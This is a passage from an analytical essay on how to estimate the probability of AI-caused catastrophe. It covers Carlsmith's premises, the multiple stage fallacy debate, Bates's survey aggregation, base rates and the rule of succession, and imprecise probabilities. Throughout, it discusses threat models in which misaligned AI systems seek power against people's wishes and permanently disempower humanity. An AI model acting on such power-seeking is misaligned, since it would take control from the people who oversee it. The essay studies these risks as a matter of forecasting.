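| Safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some will seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
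| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

The product is the probability that all six premises are true. Carlsmith points out that AI could also cause such a catastrophe if one of them were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The mixture formula applies here too, with the six premises as the model. All six are true with probability 5 percent, so adding one or two points implies a fallback probability of roughly 1 to 2 percent for the remaining 95 percent.

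The collider shows why an argument with many steps doesn't always lower the estimated risk of a disaster. Carlsmith's six steps lead to a catastrophe, so a weak step lowers the estimate, but the physicists' 30 steps led to the conclusion that the collider was safe, so a weak step raised it.

Yudkowsky has a name for a common mistake in estimates of this kind, the *multiple stage fallacy*. According to *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he divides it into three errors:

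- People don't change their view of the later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened.
- They forget that an outcome can come about without going through every stage on the list.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding enough stages can make anything look unlikely.

The essay criticises a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. He listed five ways to avoid one, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

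- People never build superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals (70 percent).
- More sophisticated methods solve the problem (70 percent).
- An AI's failed attempt to do something terrible leads people to shut such systems down (60 percent).
- A superintelligent AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

All five fail with a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent.

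Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple stage fallacy, because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. He contrasted his estimate with the forecaster Nate Silver's argument about Donald Trump, where passing the first three stages would have made Trump very likely to pass the rest. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith defends his own method similarly, arguing that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide how much it requires.

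His critic replied that saying one has taken the earlier failures into account isn't the same as doing it. Whether the 70 percent for better methods is reasonable depends on why ordinary training failed. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that aligning AI is easy, in which case any serious approach works 90 percent of the time. If it is hard, each approach works only 10 percent of the time. Ordinary training then succeeds with a probability of

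0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

which matches the reviewer's figure. But if ordinary training fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 25 to 75 percent, and better methods have only a 30 percent chance of working. Putting 30 percent in place of the second 70 percent raises the chance of catastrophe from 2.6 to about 6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that researchers would by then have learned from the failure, which would make their next attempt more likely to succeed.

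The critic also objected that the list leaves out other ways a disaster could happen, such as a gradual loss of human influence or one hostile AI among many friendly ones. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated an 8 percent chance that people misusing AI would cause a disaster.

The critic's best example uses the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. To survive superintelligent AI for the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each of those years. Someone who knows little about the year 2093 might find a 99 percent chance of surviving it reasonable. If they say the same about every year, they give AI a 63 percent chance of killing everyone within the century.

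Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six, and also as a case for a good outcome, to check whether his answer depended on how he had divided it up. He still got about 5 percent for catastrophe and 95 percent for avoiding it. He didn't think this check protected much against bias, because he was already used to the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

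### When each step is itself uncertain

A forecaster may also be unsure what probability to give each step. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed that this uncertainty can greatly affect estimates of whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the galaxy. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

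Now suppose each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but the galaxy was empty in 21 percent of simulation runs. In some runs, several factors were small at once, so each star had almost no chance of producing a civilisation. Other runs had far more than 100 civilisations, which kept the average up.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied this method to the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Forty-two people interested in AI risk gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3 percent, and Bates's headline estimate was 1.6 percent.

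Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know whether there would be any civilisations among billions of stars, and an average of 100 doesn't answer that. Bates instead wanted the probability of a single event. When someone is unsure what that probability is, their overall credence is the weighted average of the possible values, as it was for the coin drawn from a jar.

Spread in the steps' probabilities doesn't change this average if the steps are independent, because the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Suppose six steps each have a probability of 0.5. The chance that all six happen is 1/64, or about 1.6 percent, which matches Bates's figure only by coincidence. If each step is instead equally likely to have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, its average is still 0.5, so the overall chance is still 1/64. The median result falls to about 0.07 percent, but a few much higher results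 keep the average at 1/64.

Bates's results show that 1.6 percent is too low to be the overall probability. The risk was at least 50 percent in about 5 percent of the simulations, and those cases alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5 percent. The ordinary average of the simulations was about 9.7 percent. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives almost the same number without any simulation.

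The lower figure comes from a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it for n probabilities, we convert each one to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between two jars, then draw a ball from the chosen jar. One jar has 1 red ball in 100 and the other has 50. The chance of drawing red is the ordinary average, 25.5 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent, and anyone who offered bets on red at that price would lose money on average.

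The geometric mean is better suited to combining several people's forecasts of the same event, because one very high estimate has less influence on it. But its result here depends heavily on how Bates asked the question. When respondents estimated the chance of catastrophe directly, the geometric mean of their answers was 23.2 percent. When each respondent's six answers are multiplied together and the products are combined in the same way, the result is about 2.3 percent. Someone worried about the multiple stage fallacy would expect this tenfold gap, but it could also mean that respondents hadn't noticed how low a chance their own doubts about the steps implied.

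Bates cared more about the spread than about any single figure. If the risk might be either very low or very high, it could be very useful to find out which, because people would want much stronger precautions against a high risk. That is a good reason to report the range, but it doesn't lower the probability of a catastrophe.

Bates also acknowledged that the method breaks down if the steps are correlated, as the good features of a society can be, because picking each answer at random treats the steps as independent. Take the six steps that each have a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and suppose that all are high together or all are low together, with equal chances. The probability that all six happen is then

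0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

or 17 times as high as 1/64, although the forecaster is exactly as unsure about each step as before. If controlling advanced AI turns out to be very hard, for example, developers are more likely to release unsafe systems, those systems are more likely to seek power, and people are less likely to stop them.

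## Whether ignorance should return an estimate to a low base rate

A forecaster who distrusts a detailed model needs a fallback estimate, and many people use a base rate. No new technology has wiped out humanity, so the base rate for such a disaster seems very low. On this view, ignorance should move an estimate of disaster toward zero rather than one half.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Tyler Cowen's March 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution is the best-known defence of something like this view. He argued that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change and so have little sense of how unpredictable it is. People can imperfectly predict a technology's short-term effects, but nobody foresaw where printing or fossil fuels would lead. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely.

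Cowen also gave a reason to distrust people who have thought about disaster for a long time. He argued that destroying is easier than creating, so it is easy to tell a story in which everything blows up, while a good future depends on many things fitting together in ways nobody can describe in advance. People who start with a blank slate and keep arguing will therefore become more and more pessimistic. As an example, he imagined someone objecting to the first use of fire because everything would burn.

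This bias may well be real, but knowing about it isn't enough to work out how far to lower an estimate. Critics also replied that a prediction can be reliable without being specific. Someone who saw people master fire could have guessed that they would come to dominate other animals and destroy much of what those animals needed, without foreseeing any later invention. People who expect a more capable AI to take control of the future think their prediction is similarly broad and doesn't depend on any one story.

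### Alexander's reply and Cowen's answer

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He said people had earlier made the same mistake about timing, assuming powerful AI was far away because nobody knew when it would arrive.

Alexander looked for a better argument in the essay and came up with three. One is that extinction is only one possibility among a hundred, which he answered with his story of the alien starship. Another is that anything nobody has proved has a probability of zero. By his account, doctors early in the Covid pandemic said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people and treated this as a reason to relax, although nobody had studied the question.

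The remaining argument is much stronger. Things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so an estimate should stay near zero without good evidence, which nobody has under deep uncertainty. Alexander accepts this reasoning in ordinary cases. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he assumes it doesn't, because most things don't. But he wouldn't know which base rate to use for an approaching alien starship, and he thinks AI smarter than humans presents the same difficulty.

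Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling Alexander's account of his essay "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored historical reasoning, competition with China, *Knightian uncertainty* (uncertainty that people can't express as probabilities) and, above all, the point that AI was coming anyway. Cowen also suggested that people can't make AI much safer until they have seen more of it. Alexander replied in turn, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, they were partly arguing about whether he had misread the essay.

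Alexander left out an important part of Cowen's argument. Cowen had imagined readers asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that nobody could stay on the ground, because the long period of slow change and American dominance was ending with or without AI.

That argument is about what to do, and it doesn't show that disaster is unlikely. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent if the United States develops AI quickly, and 35 percent if it waits and another country takes the lead. Going ahead is the better choice, but the chance of disaster is still 30 percent. Cowen could accept a number close to Alexander's 33 percent and recommend the same policy. Knightian uncertainty doesn't support a low estimate either, because someone who can't put a probability on extinction has no basis for calling it improbable.

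### What the rule of succession gives

Alexander used two rough counts to show how much the base rate depends on the reference class. None of the perhaps 100 major inventions since agriculture began has killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0 percent. But about a dozen times, one intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one, and by his count the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, so the base rate is about 100 percent. Users of the forum LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis".

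A short record can't justify a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent. Laplace's rule of succession gives more cautious figures. If s of n past cases ended in disaster, the probability that the next one will is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

| Reference class | Past cases | Disasters | Probability of disaster next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1/102, or about 1% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 13/14, or about 93% |
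| AI smarter than humans | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Laplace's followers derive the rule by assuming that every case has the same unknown chance of disaster and that the cases are otherwise independent. They start by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then give more weight to the values that fit the record well. The formula gives the weighted average of these values. With no record, the average is 1/2, the same estimate that the principle of indifference gives.

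With that starting assumption, narrowing the class to cases that resemble AI more closely raises the estimate toward one half, even if the narrower class contains no disasters, because fewer cases remain to outweigh the assumption. No disasters in 100 cases gives about 1 percent, but no disasters in 10 cases gives 8 percent, and none in 2 cases gives 25 percent. Someone who already believed that technologies are nearly always safe could start instead as though they had seen 1 disaster in 1,000 cases. They would then give AI a 0.1 percent chance of disaster before counting any inventions, and about 0.09 percent after counting all 100.

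Forecasters also have to decide what counts as a case. Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that humanity survives a century of using a new technology with no record. If a case is a century, the rule gives 1/2. If a case is a year, the rule gives only a 1/101 chance of surviving 100 years in a row. The answers differ because treating every yearly chance of survival as equally likely is a different assumption from treating every chance per century as equally likely. Similarly, assuming that every edge length of a cube is equally likely differs from assuming that every volume is.

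Someone who thinks AI belongs equally to both of Alexander's classes might average the two results and get 47 percent. If they put all 112 cases in one class, the rule gives 13/114, or about 11 percent. Both calculations use the same record, so choosing between them requires a theory of what makes a new thing dangerous.

### Whether successor species are a sound reference class

Alexander offered the second count to show how easily someone can counter one base rate with another, and he didn't adopt its result. The count has serious weaknesses as evidence.

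A species can disappear without being killed off, because its descendants evolve into a new species. Extinction also looks normal for human-like species in the fossil record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reports that the median human-like species lasted about 970,000 years, after correcting for gaps in the record. If the risk of extinction stayed constant, a species that appeared 3 million years ago would have only about a 12 percent chance of still being alive. Its absence today is therefore weak evidence that a cleverer species destroyed it, although cleverer species may also have destroyed some of the species used to calculate that median.

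Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that our lineage probably drove some of its relatives to extinction. The Neanderthals are a likely example, but they were our cousins and not our ancestors, so they don't fit Alexander's description. If only two of his dozen cases were clear displacements and we ignored the rest, the rule would give 3/4 instead of 13/14. That calculation still treats the cases as independent, although they come from the same small branch of the evolutionary tree.

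Unlike the list of inventions, the class involves competition with something more intelligent. So does a larger set of cases, because nearly every animal now shares the planet with humans. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, under 2 percent of the 29,400 species it covers. That base rate is much lower than Alexander's.

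However, only about 9 of those species would have disappeared by 2050 at the natural rate. People have already wiped out about 60 times that number, mostly without meaning to. Another 515 species are close to extinction, and those that aren't in danger still depend on what people decide to do with their habitats. If P(doom) includes a permanent loss of control, a species that survives can still count as a bad outcome, so the base rate for doom in this class could be far above 2 percent.

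### How often humanity would die out naturally

The best-supported low base rate is for natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper limit for it from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance is 1 in 10, so the true risk is probably lower than 1 in 87,000 too. If the record includes the whole genus *Homo*, about 2 million years old, the same 1 in 10 standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01 percent per century.

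This method has the advantage of not requiring a list of dangers. The record covers asteroids and giant volcanoes, as well as any natural danger that scientists haven't discovered, provided it was as threatening in the past as it is now. The rule of succession gives a similar answer. After 2,000 centuries without extinction, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1/2,002, or about 0.05 percent.

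The obvious objection is that only survivors can study their own history, a point Tegmark and Bostrom raised about particle colliders. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. When this ability depends on a single chance event, the effect raises the 1 in 14,000 limit by at most about a fifth.

The reason is that species that survived a high risk by luck would usually be young. If species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that ever did science would mostly have started in about 1,000 years and would find that their species had a short history, whereas humans have found that theirs is long.

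The argument fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because every species that did science would then have a long history, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Given so much variation among humans, science could probably have developed at a different time.

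They also compared their limits with records that luck of this kind shouldn't affect:

- The highest estimate they found for the typical extinction rate of mammals is 1.8 species per year for every million species.
- Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years.
- There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

By one estimate, large volcanic eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the highest limit on the rate of human extinction would allow. But archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after the most severe eruption of the last 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. So most large eruptions probably don't come close to killing everyone.

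### Why a natural rate may not apply to a new technology

None of this limits the risk from something our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. A biologist in 1900 who relied on the vertebrate record of the last 2 million years would have predicted about 9 vertebrate extinctions by 2050, and would have been badly wrong because the cause of extinctions had changed.

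Even a cautious estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear weapons exceeds the limits on natural extinction risk. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one half. If he was right, and only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest limit for natural extinction.

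The natural rate can still help check some claims. Someone who says that a naturally occurring disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they were. That might be true, but it needs an explanation. The same check is much weaker for AI, because there was no AI in the past to provide a risk for comparison.

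Cowen's defenders could answer that the list of 100 inventions contains many earlier examples of this kind of novelty. But the list also has a survivor problem, since a civilisation that destroyed itself with its fortieth invention would never compile a list of 100. Most of the inventions on it, such as ploughs and telescopes, also couldn't have killed everyone however people used them, so their good record is weak evidence about the safety of an invention that might.

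### The prior against living at a special time

William MacAskill gives a broader argument for starting with a low estimate. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he examines the claim that people today are among the most influential who will ever live, meaning that they can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of resources directly. The claim could be true if this is a uniquely dangerous period, or if AI will soon set the values that govern the rest of the future. He concludes that it is quite unlikely to be true.

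If civilisation lasts for a very long time, almost everyone will live later than us, and only a few people can be the most influential. *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, says he starts from the view that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class. On that view, the *prior*, or the probability before considering specific evidence, that we are among the most influential people is tiny.

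An earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, illustrates the point with the *Bayes factor*, the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000. Under certain assumptions, a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. Researchers call a factor of 100 decisive.

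MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about AI could provide a Bayes factor anywhere near 10,000. People living through the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution or the world wars might also have found good reasons to think their time was decisive. If our time were the most influential, we would certainly see apparent evidence of it. If it weren't, he thought there might still be a 1 percent chance of seeing such evidence. That gives a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. His own estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he called that range "very made-up and very unstable".

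MacAskill later added a note to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* saying he had stated the argument from priors very poorly, and he revised it in the article. The choice of prior is still the weakest part of the argument, because we know we aren't a random sample of everyone who will ever live. We live before anyone has settled other planets and soon after the invention of nuclear weapons.

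The rule of succession gives a very different prior. Suppose every century has the same unknown chance of permanently settling the course of history, and no century has done so yet. The table shows how the starting probability changes, and the probability after updating on evidence with a Bayes factor of 100.

| Starting assumption | Prior for this century | After evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 |
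|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's illustration | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, none decisive | 1 in 2,002 | 5% |
| 100 centuries since early farming, none decisive | 1 in 102 | 50% |

The three results range from one in a thousand to even odds, although the evidence about the present is the same in each row. The event in the lower rows differs slightly from MacAskill's, since a century could settle history without anyone having been able to influence the result. But the comparison shows that his low answer depends on treating early and late centuries alike. If history can be settled only once, an early century is more likely to settle it than a later one, which can do so only if no earlier century has.

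MacAskill's conclusion also does not imply that disaster is unlikely. He points out that if extinction were likely and nobody could do anything about it, the present would not be influential. Nor would it be the most influential time if the danger were going to be greater later. Catastrophe could be likely this century in either case. And the prior is tiny only if the future contains a vast number of people, which is much of what people who fear extinction doubt.

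Bayes factors are still a good way to judge how much a low base rate matters. Raising the 1 percent base rate for major inventions to Alexander's 33 percent takes a factor of about 50, which is strong but not decisive evidence. Raising the natural rate of 0.01 percent per century to 33 percent takes a factor of more than 4,000. An argument about AI that would be convincing against the first base rate would barely matter against the second, so people who agree on how good the argument is can still disagree about the risk.

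### What low estimates from forecasters rest on

Skilled forecasters generally start from base rates, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament they gave lower estimates of extinction from AI than the specialists did. Alexander mentioned a survey that he thought put the median AI researcher's estimate at 5 to 10 percent. The question's format affects such estimates, but the gap between the groups also reflects disagreement about which estimate to start from and how much weight to give the arguments.

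Some people give low estimates because they think those who believe in the danger must prove it. Cowen thinks the worriers need to make a more convincing case, according to a podcast description quoted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, partly agreed in a comment that Cowen republished on Marginal Revolution (2023). Ngo said that researchers in the field hadn't tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, and that he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case. But he doubted that a formal model would reveal much, and thought it was enough to show that AI seeking power against people's wishes was a credible scientific hypothesis worth investigating.

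The missing papers are evidence against the danger only if researchers would probably have written them if the danger were real. Few academics worked on the subject in 2023, so there might have been few papers even if the danger was real. The shortage is more a reason to doubt high estimates than to be confident in low ones.

Another reason for low estimates is that most dangers are unlikely to cause extinction, which requires that no group of survivors able to recover remains. *Extinction of the human species* adds that people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. But the review warns that further breakthroughs may make more devastating weapons possible.

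Some people who give low estimates have also looked at the specific arguments about AI and rejected them. A participant in the tournament, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, said that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious critics such as Quintin Pope, co-author of the parody about overfitting. Someone who gives a low estimate for this reason isn't relying on ignorance. The same participant said that the tournament wasn't designed for exploring particular disagreements in depth. So the disagreement that remained between two groups at the end was weak evidence that neither had a good answer to the other.

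We can also judge forecasters' estimates by their record on the speed of AI progress. As Alexander noted, AI has moved faster since 2017 than most people expected. Whether that should raise a forecaster's estimate of extinction depends on how they reached it. For example, two forecasters could both give a 0.5 percent chance that AI smarter than humans will arrive by 2100 and cause extinction, but arrive at that number by different reasoning.

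| | Chance that such AI arrives | Chance of extinction if it does | Overall estimate | Estimate once arrival is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 25% | 0.5% | 25% |

If both learn that such AI is certain to arrive, the first forecaster's estimate doubles, while the second's becomes 50 times as high. Being wrong about speed is therefore a serious problem for people who gave low estimates because they thought advanced AI was far away, but a minor one for people who thought it would be safe. It could matter more for those who expected safety if faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, because the figures in the middle column would then rise too.

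A forecaster might also have underestimated AI progress by extrapolating from slower decades, as the biologist in 1900 would have extrapolated from slower extinctions. If they estimated the chance of human extinction in the same way, their mistake about progress is a reason to doubt that estimate too. But it isn't evidence that people who predicted rapid progress are right about the danger, because predicting AI's effects on people takes different knowledge from predicting its capabilities.

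Nobody can score the forecasts of extinction themselves, because if it happened, nobody would be left to compare the estimates. Survival so far is also a weak test of them, since someone who gives a 30 percent chance of extinction by 2100 may expect nearly all of that risk to come after AI becomes much more powerful than people.

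## Whether ignorance should be given a single number

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against the result, and base rates that differ by a factor of a hundred can seem equally reasonable starting points. Some philosophers conclude that a person who knows this little shouldn't have a single credence. On their view, it is a mistake to answer 5, 50 or 95 percent when asked whether the future will go well.

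### Norton's argument that ignorance is not a probability

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that complete ignorance shouldn't change when somebody merely describes the possibilities differently. In an example he borrows from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody knows which. Equal credences give France a probability of 1/3, or 1/2 if we combine Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles".

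Norton also thinks that a completely ignorant person should be no more confident in a statement than in its negation. Suppose a spy is about to receive a coded message about land and sea and has no idea what is true. In one code book, the number 6 means "sea". The spy then learns that the sender is using another book, in which 6 means "not sea". This shouldn't change how confident the spy is that message 6 is true, because the spy knew nothing about either statement.

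If a statement and its negation have the same probability, that probability must be 1/2. The messages "land and sea", "land but not sea", "sea but not land" and "neither" would then each have a probability of 1/2. Their probabilities would add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the messages must be true. The colours of the unseen book cover also had a total above 1.

Jaynes hoped to find the right starting distribution by requiring it to stay the same under changes that make no difference to what a person knows. Norton replies that someone sufficiently ignorant faces too many such changes. Suppose all we know about a quantity x is that it lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it equally well by 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. This swaps the values below 0.5 with those above, so half the probability must lie below 0.5. We could also describe it by

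1 − √(2x − x²)

Applying this formula twice gives back x, so neither description is more basic than the other. But the formula swaps the values below about 0.29 with those above, so half the probability must lie below 0.29. For half to lie below 0.5 as well, there must be no chance that x is between 0.29 and 0.5, which is a strange thing for an ignorant person to believe. Norton proves that no distribution satisfies every condition of this kind.

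He concludes that complete ignorance is a single degree of belief, which isn't a number and applies equally to every statement that could be true or false. A completely ignorant person has the same attitude to "Ireland" and to "the British Isles", even though the second includes the first.

But people aren't completely ignorant about the future, and Norton accepts that equal probabilities can be right for someone who knows enough to choose the correct partition of the possibilities. His argument is a good objection to saying "we know nothing, so it's 50 percent", but not to reaching 50 percent by weighing evidence.

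### Ranges of probability

A less drastic proposal would keep probabilities but allow a person to have more than one for the same claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* discusses what credence someone should have that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If the answer is 0.75, it is hard to explain why it shouldn't be 0.75001. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce held that credences should be unspecific when the evidence is this unspecific.

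An *imprecise probability* is a range or set of probabilities used instead of a single number. In Joyce's version, a person's state of belief resembles a committee. Each member has precise credences and follows the usual rules for holding and updating them. The person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' credences in rain range from 20 to 60 percent, the person thinks rain is at least 20 percent likely but has no view on whether it is more likely than not.

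The range from 0 to 1 then represents complete ignorance. It passes both of Norton's tests, at least on the surface. If a statement has this range, so does its negation, and "Ireland" and "the British Isles" can both have it.

Norton objects that each committee member's credences still add up to 1, and an ignorant person's attitudes shouldn't. Suppose one member gives each of the three countries 1/3. If we swap each statement with its negation, each country gets 2/3, and these numbers add up to 2, so they aren't probabilities. The swap therefore changes the committee as a whole, but not the ranges. I think the ranges are what matter when deciding how to act, so this is a weak objection to using them in practice.

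A range from 0 to 1 is very different from a firm credence of one half. Someone who has tested a coin for years and found it fair should be willing to pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Someone with the full range has no such price, because their range allows the ticket to be worth anything from almost nothing to almost a dollar. "Fifty-fifty" is therefore a poor way for a completely ignorant person to report their beliefs.

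A single distribution can also turn ignorance into a confident forecast. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott argued that people can predict how long humanity will last without knowing anything about the dangers it faces. If nothing suggests that we come especially early or late among all the people who will ever live, there is a 5 percent chance that we are among the first twentieth of them. So there is a 95 percent chance that the total will be less than 20 times the number born so far. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, objects that we shouldn't be able to learn something from nothing, and argues that using a set of distributions instead of one removes the puzzle.

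Critics of ranges object that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. If 0.55 is too precise, they argue, "0.4 to 0.7" seems no better. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, grants that the endpoints are also arbitrary and suggests that the real boundaries are vague, like the boundary of a heap of sand. But having to make some choices arbitrarily doesn't justify making all of them that way.

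### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to ranges concerns how people would act on them. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) admits that ranges look attractive. He imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact probability seems right for the next object being toothpaste, and a range such as 10 to 80 percent seems natural.

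But suppose someone has that range for a statement H and is about to receive two offers, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

The person knows that both offers are coming, will learn nothing new about H in between, and cares only about money. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5.

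If H has probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Someone with a single credence in H wants A if that credence is below 60 percent and B if it is above 40 percent, so they always want at least one bet. For someone with a range of 10 to 80 percent, A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Neither bet is clearly good, so it seems reasonable to refuse A and then B. But this person ends up with nothing, when accepting both bets would have guaranteed $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person never has a range.

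An earlier blog post, *Combining Bets* (2008), drew a milder lesson from the same bets. It may be reasonable to refuse either bet alone, but crazy to refuse both when someone offers them together. Elga thinks this can't be right when the offers come one after the other. Once bet A has gone, bet B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat B differently in the two cases.

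Elga considers several other ways to defend the use of ranges. One is for a person to bet according to the middle of their range, 45 percent, so that a ticket paying $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to them. But evidence too poor to support an exact probability should also be too poor to support an exact price. Another is to say that refusing A narrows the range to between 60 and 80 percent, so that the person would then take B. Elga objects that by the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident that it will rain, although their choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.

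Another suggestion is that anyone who refuses A should at the same time plan to accept B, and then keep to the plan. Elga sees no reason for someone who cares only about money to keep to it. Defenders can answer with the case of a traveller stranded in the desert who can get a lift only by sincerely promising to pay on arrival, when paying will no longer bring any benefit. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay already accepts that an earlier commitment can settle a later choice. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and said that refusing both bets can be rational.

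There is also a rule that allows ranges and avoids the problem, as Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, acknowledged after other philosophers pointed it out. The rule is to choose the action whose average result is best at the least favourable probability in the range. Someone who follows it and thinks ahead would reason backwards from the second offer:

- If they have taken A, adding B guarantees $5, while keeping A alone could be worth as little as −$5. They would take B.
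- If they have refused A, taking B could be worth as little as −$7.50, while refusing is worth nothing. They would refuse B.

They therefore end up with $5 if they take A and nothing if they refuse it, so they take both bets. Chandler also replied, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga had not shown that only people with exact credences can avoid this mistake.

The worst-case rule also has a strange drawback, because people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant. Suppose their range for H is 0 to 1, and someone offers them a bet that wins $15 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. They would take it, since it is worth $2.50 on average. But suppose a friend is about to tell them whether "the coin landed heads" and "H is true" are either both true or both false. If the friend says yes, the coin landed heads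 only if H is true, so the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1 as well. If the friend says no, the coin landed heads only if H is false, so the range is the same. Either way they would now refuse the bet, so beforehand they would pay almost $2.50 to keep the friend quiet.

Elga's conclusion still has defenders, including Grilo (2026), whose forum post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* shares the title of Elga's paper. But even if the conclusion is correct, it doesn't support one half in particular. Elga says that several credences might be reasonable on the same evidence, provided that each is exact. Credences of 2 percent and 98 percent in a good future would both meet this condition.

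### Ranges that evidence cannot narrow

Another objection is that someone who starts from complete ignorance may never learn anything. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Suppose somebody is about to toss a coin that may be biased in any way. Laplace's rule of succession is one case of a more general formula. After s heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

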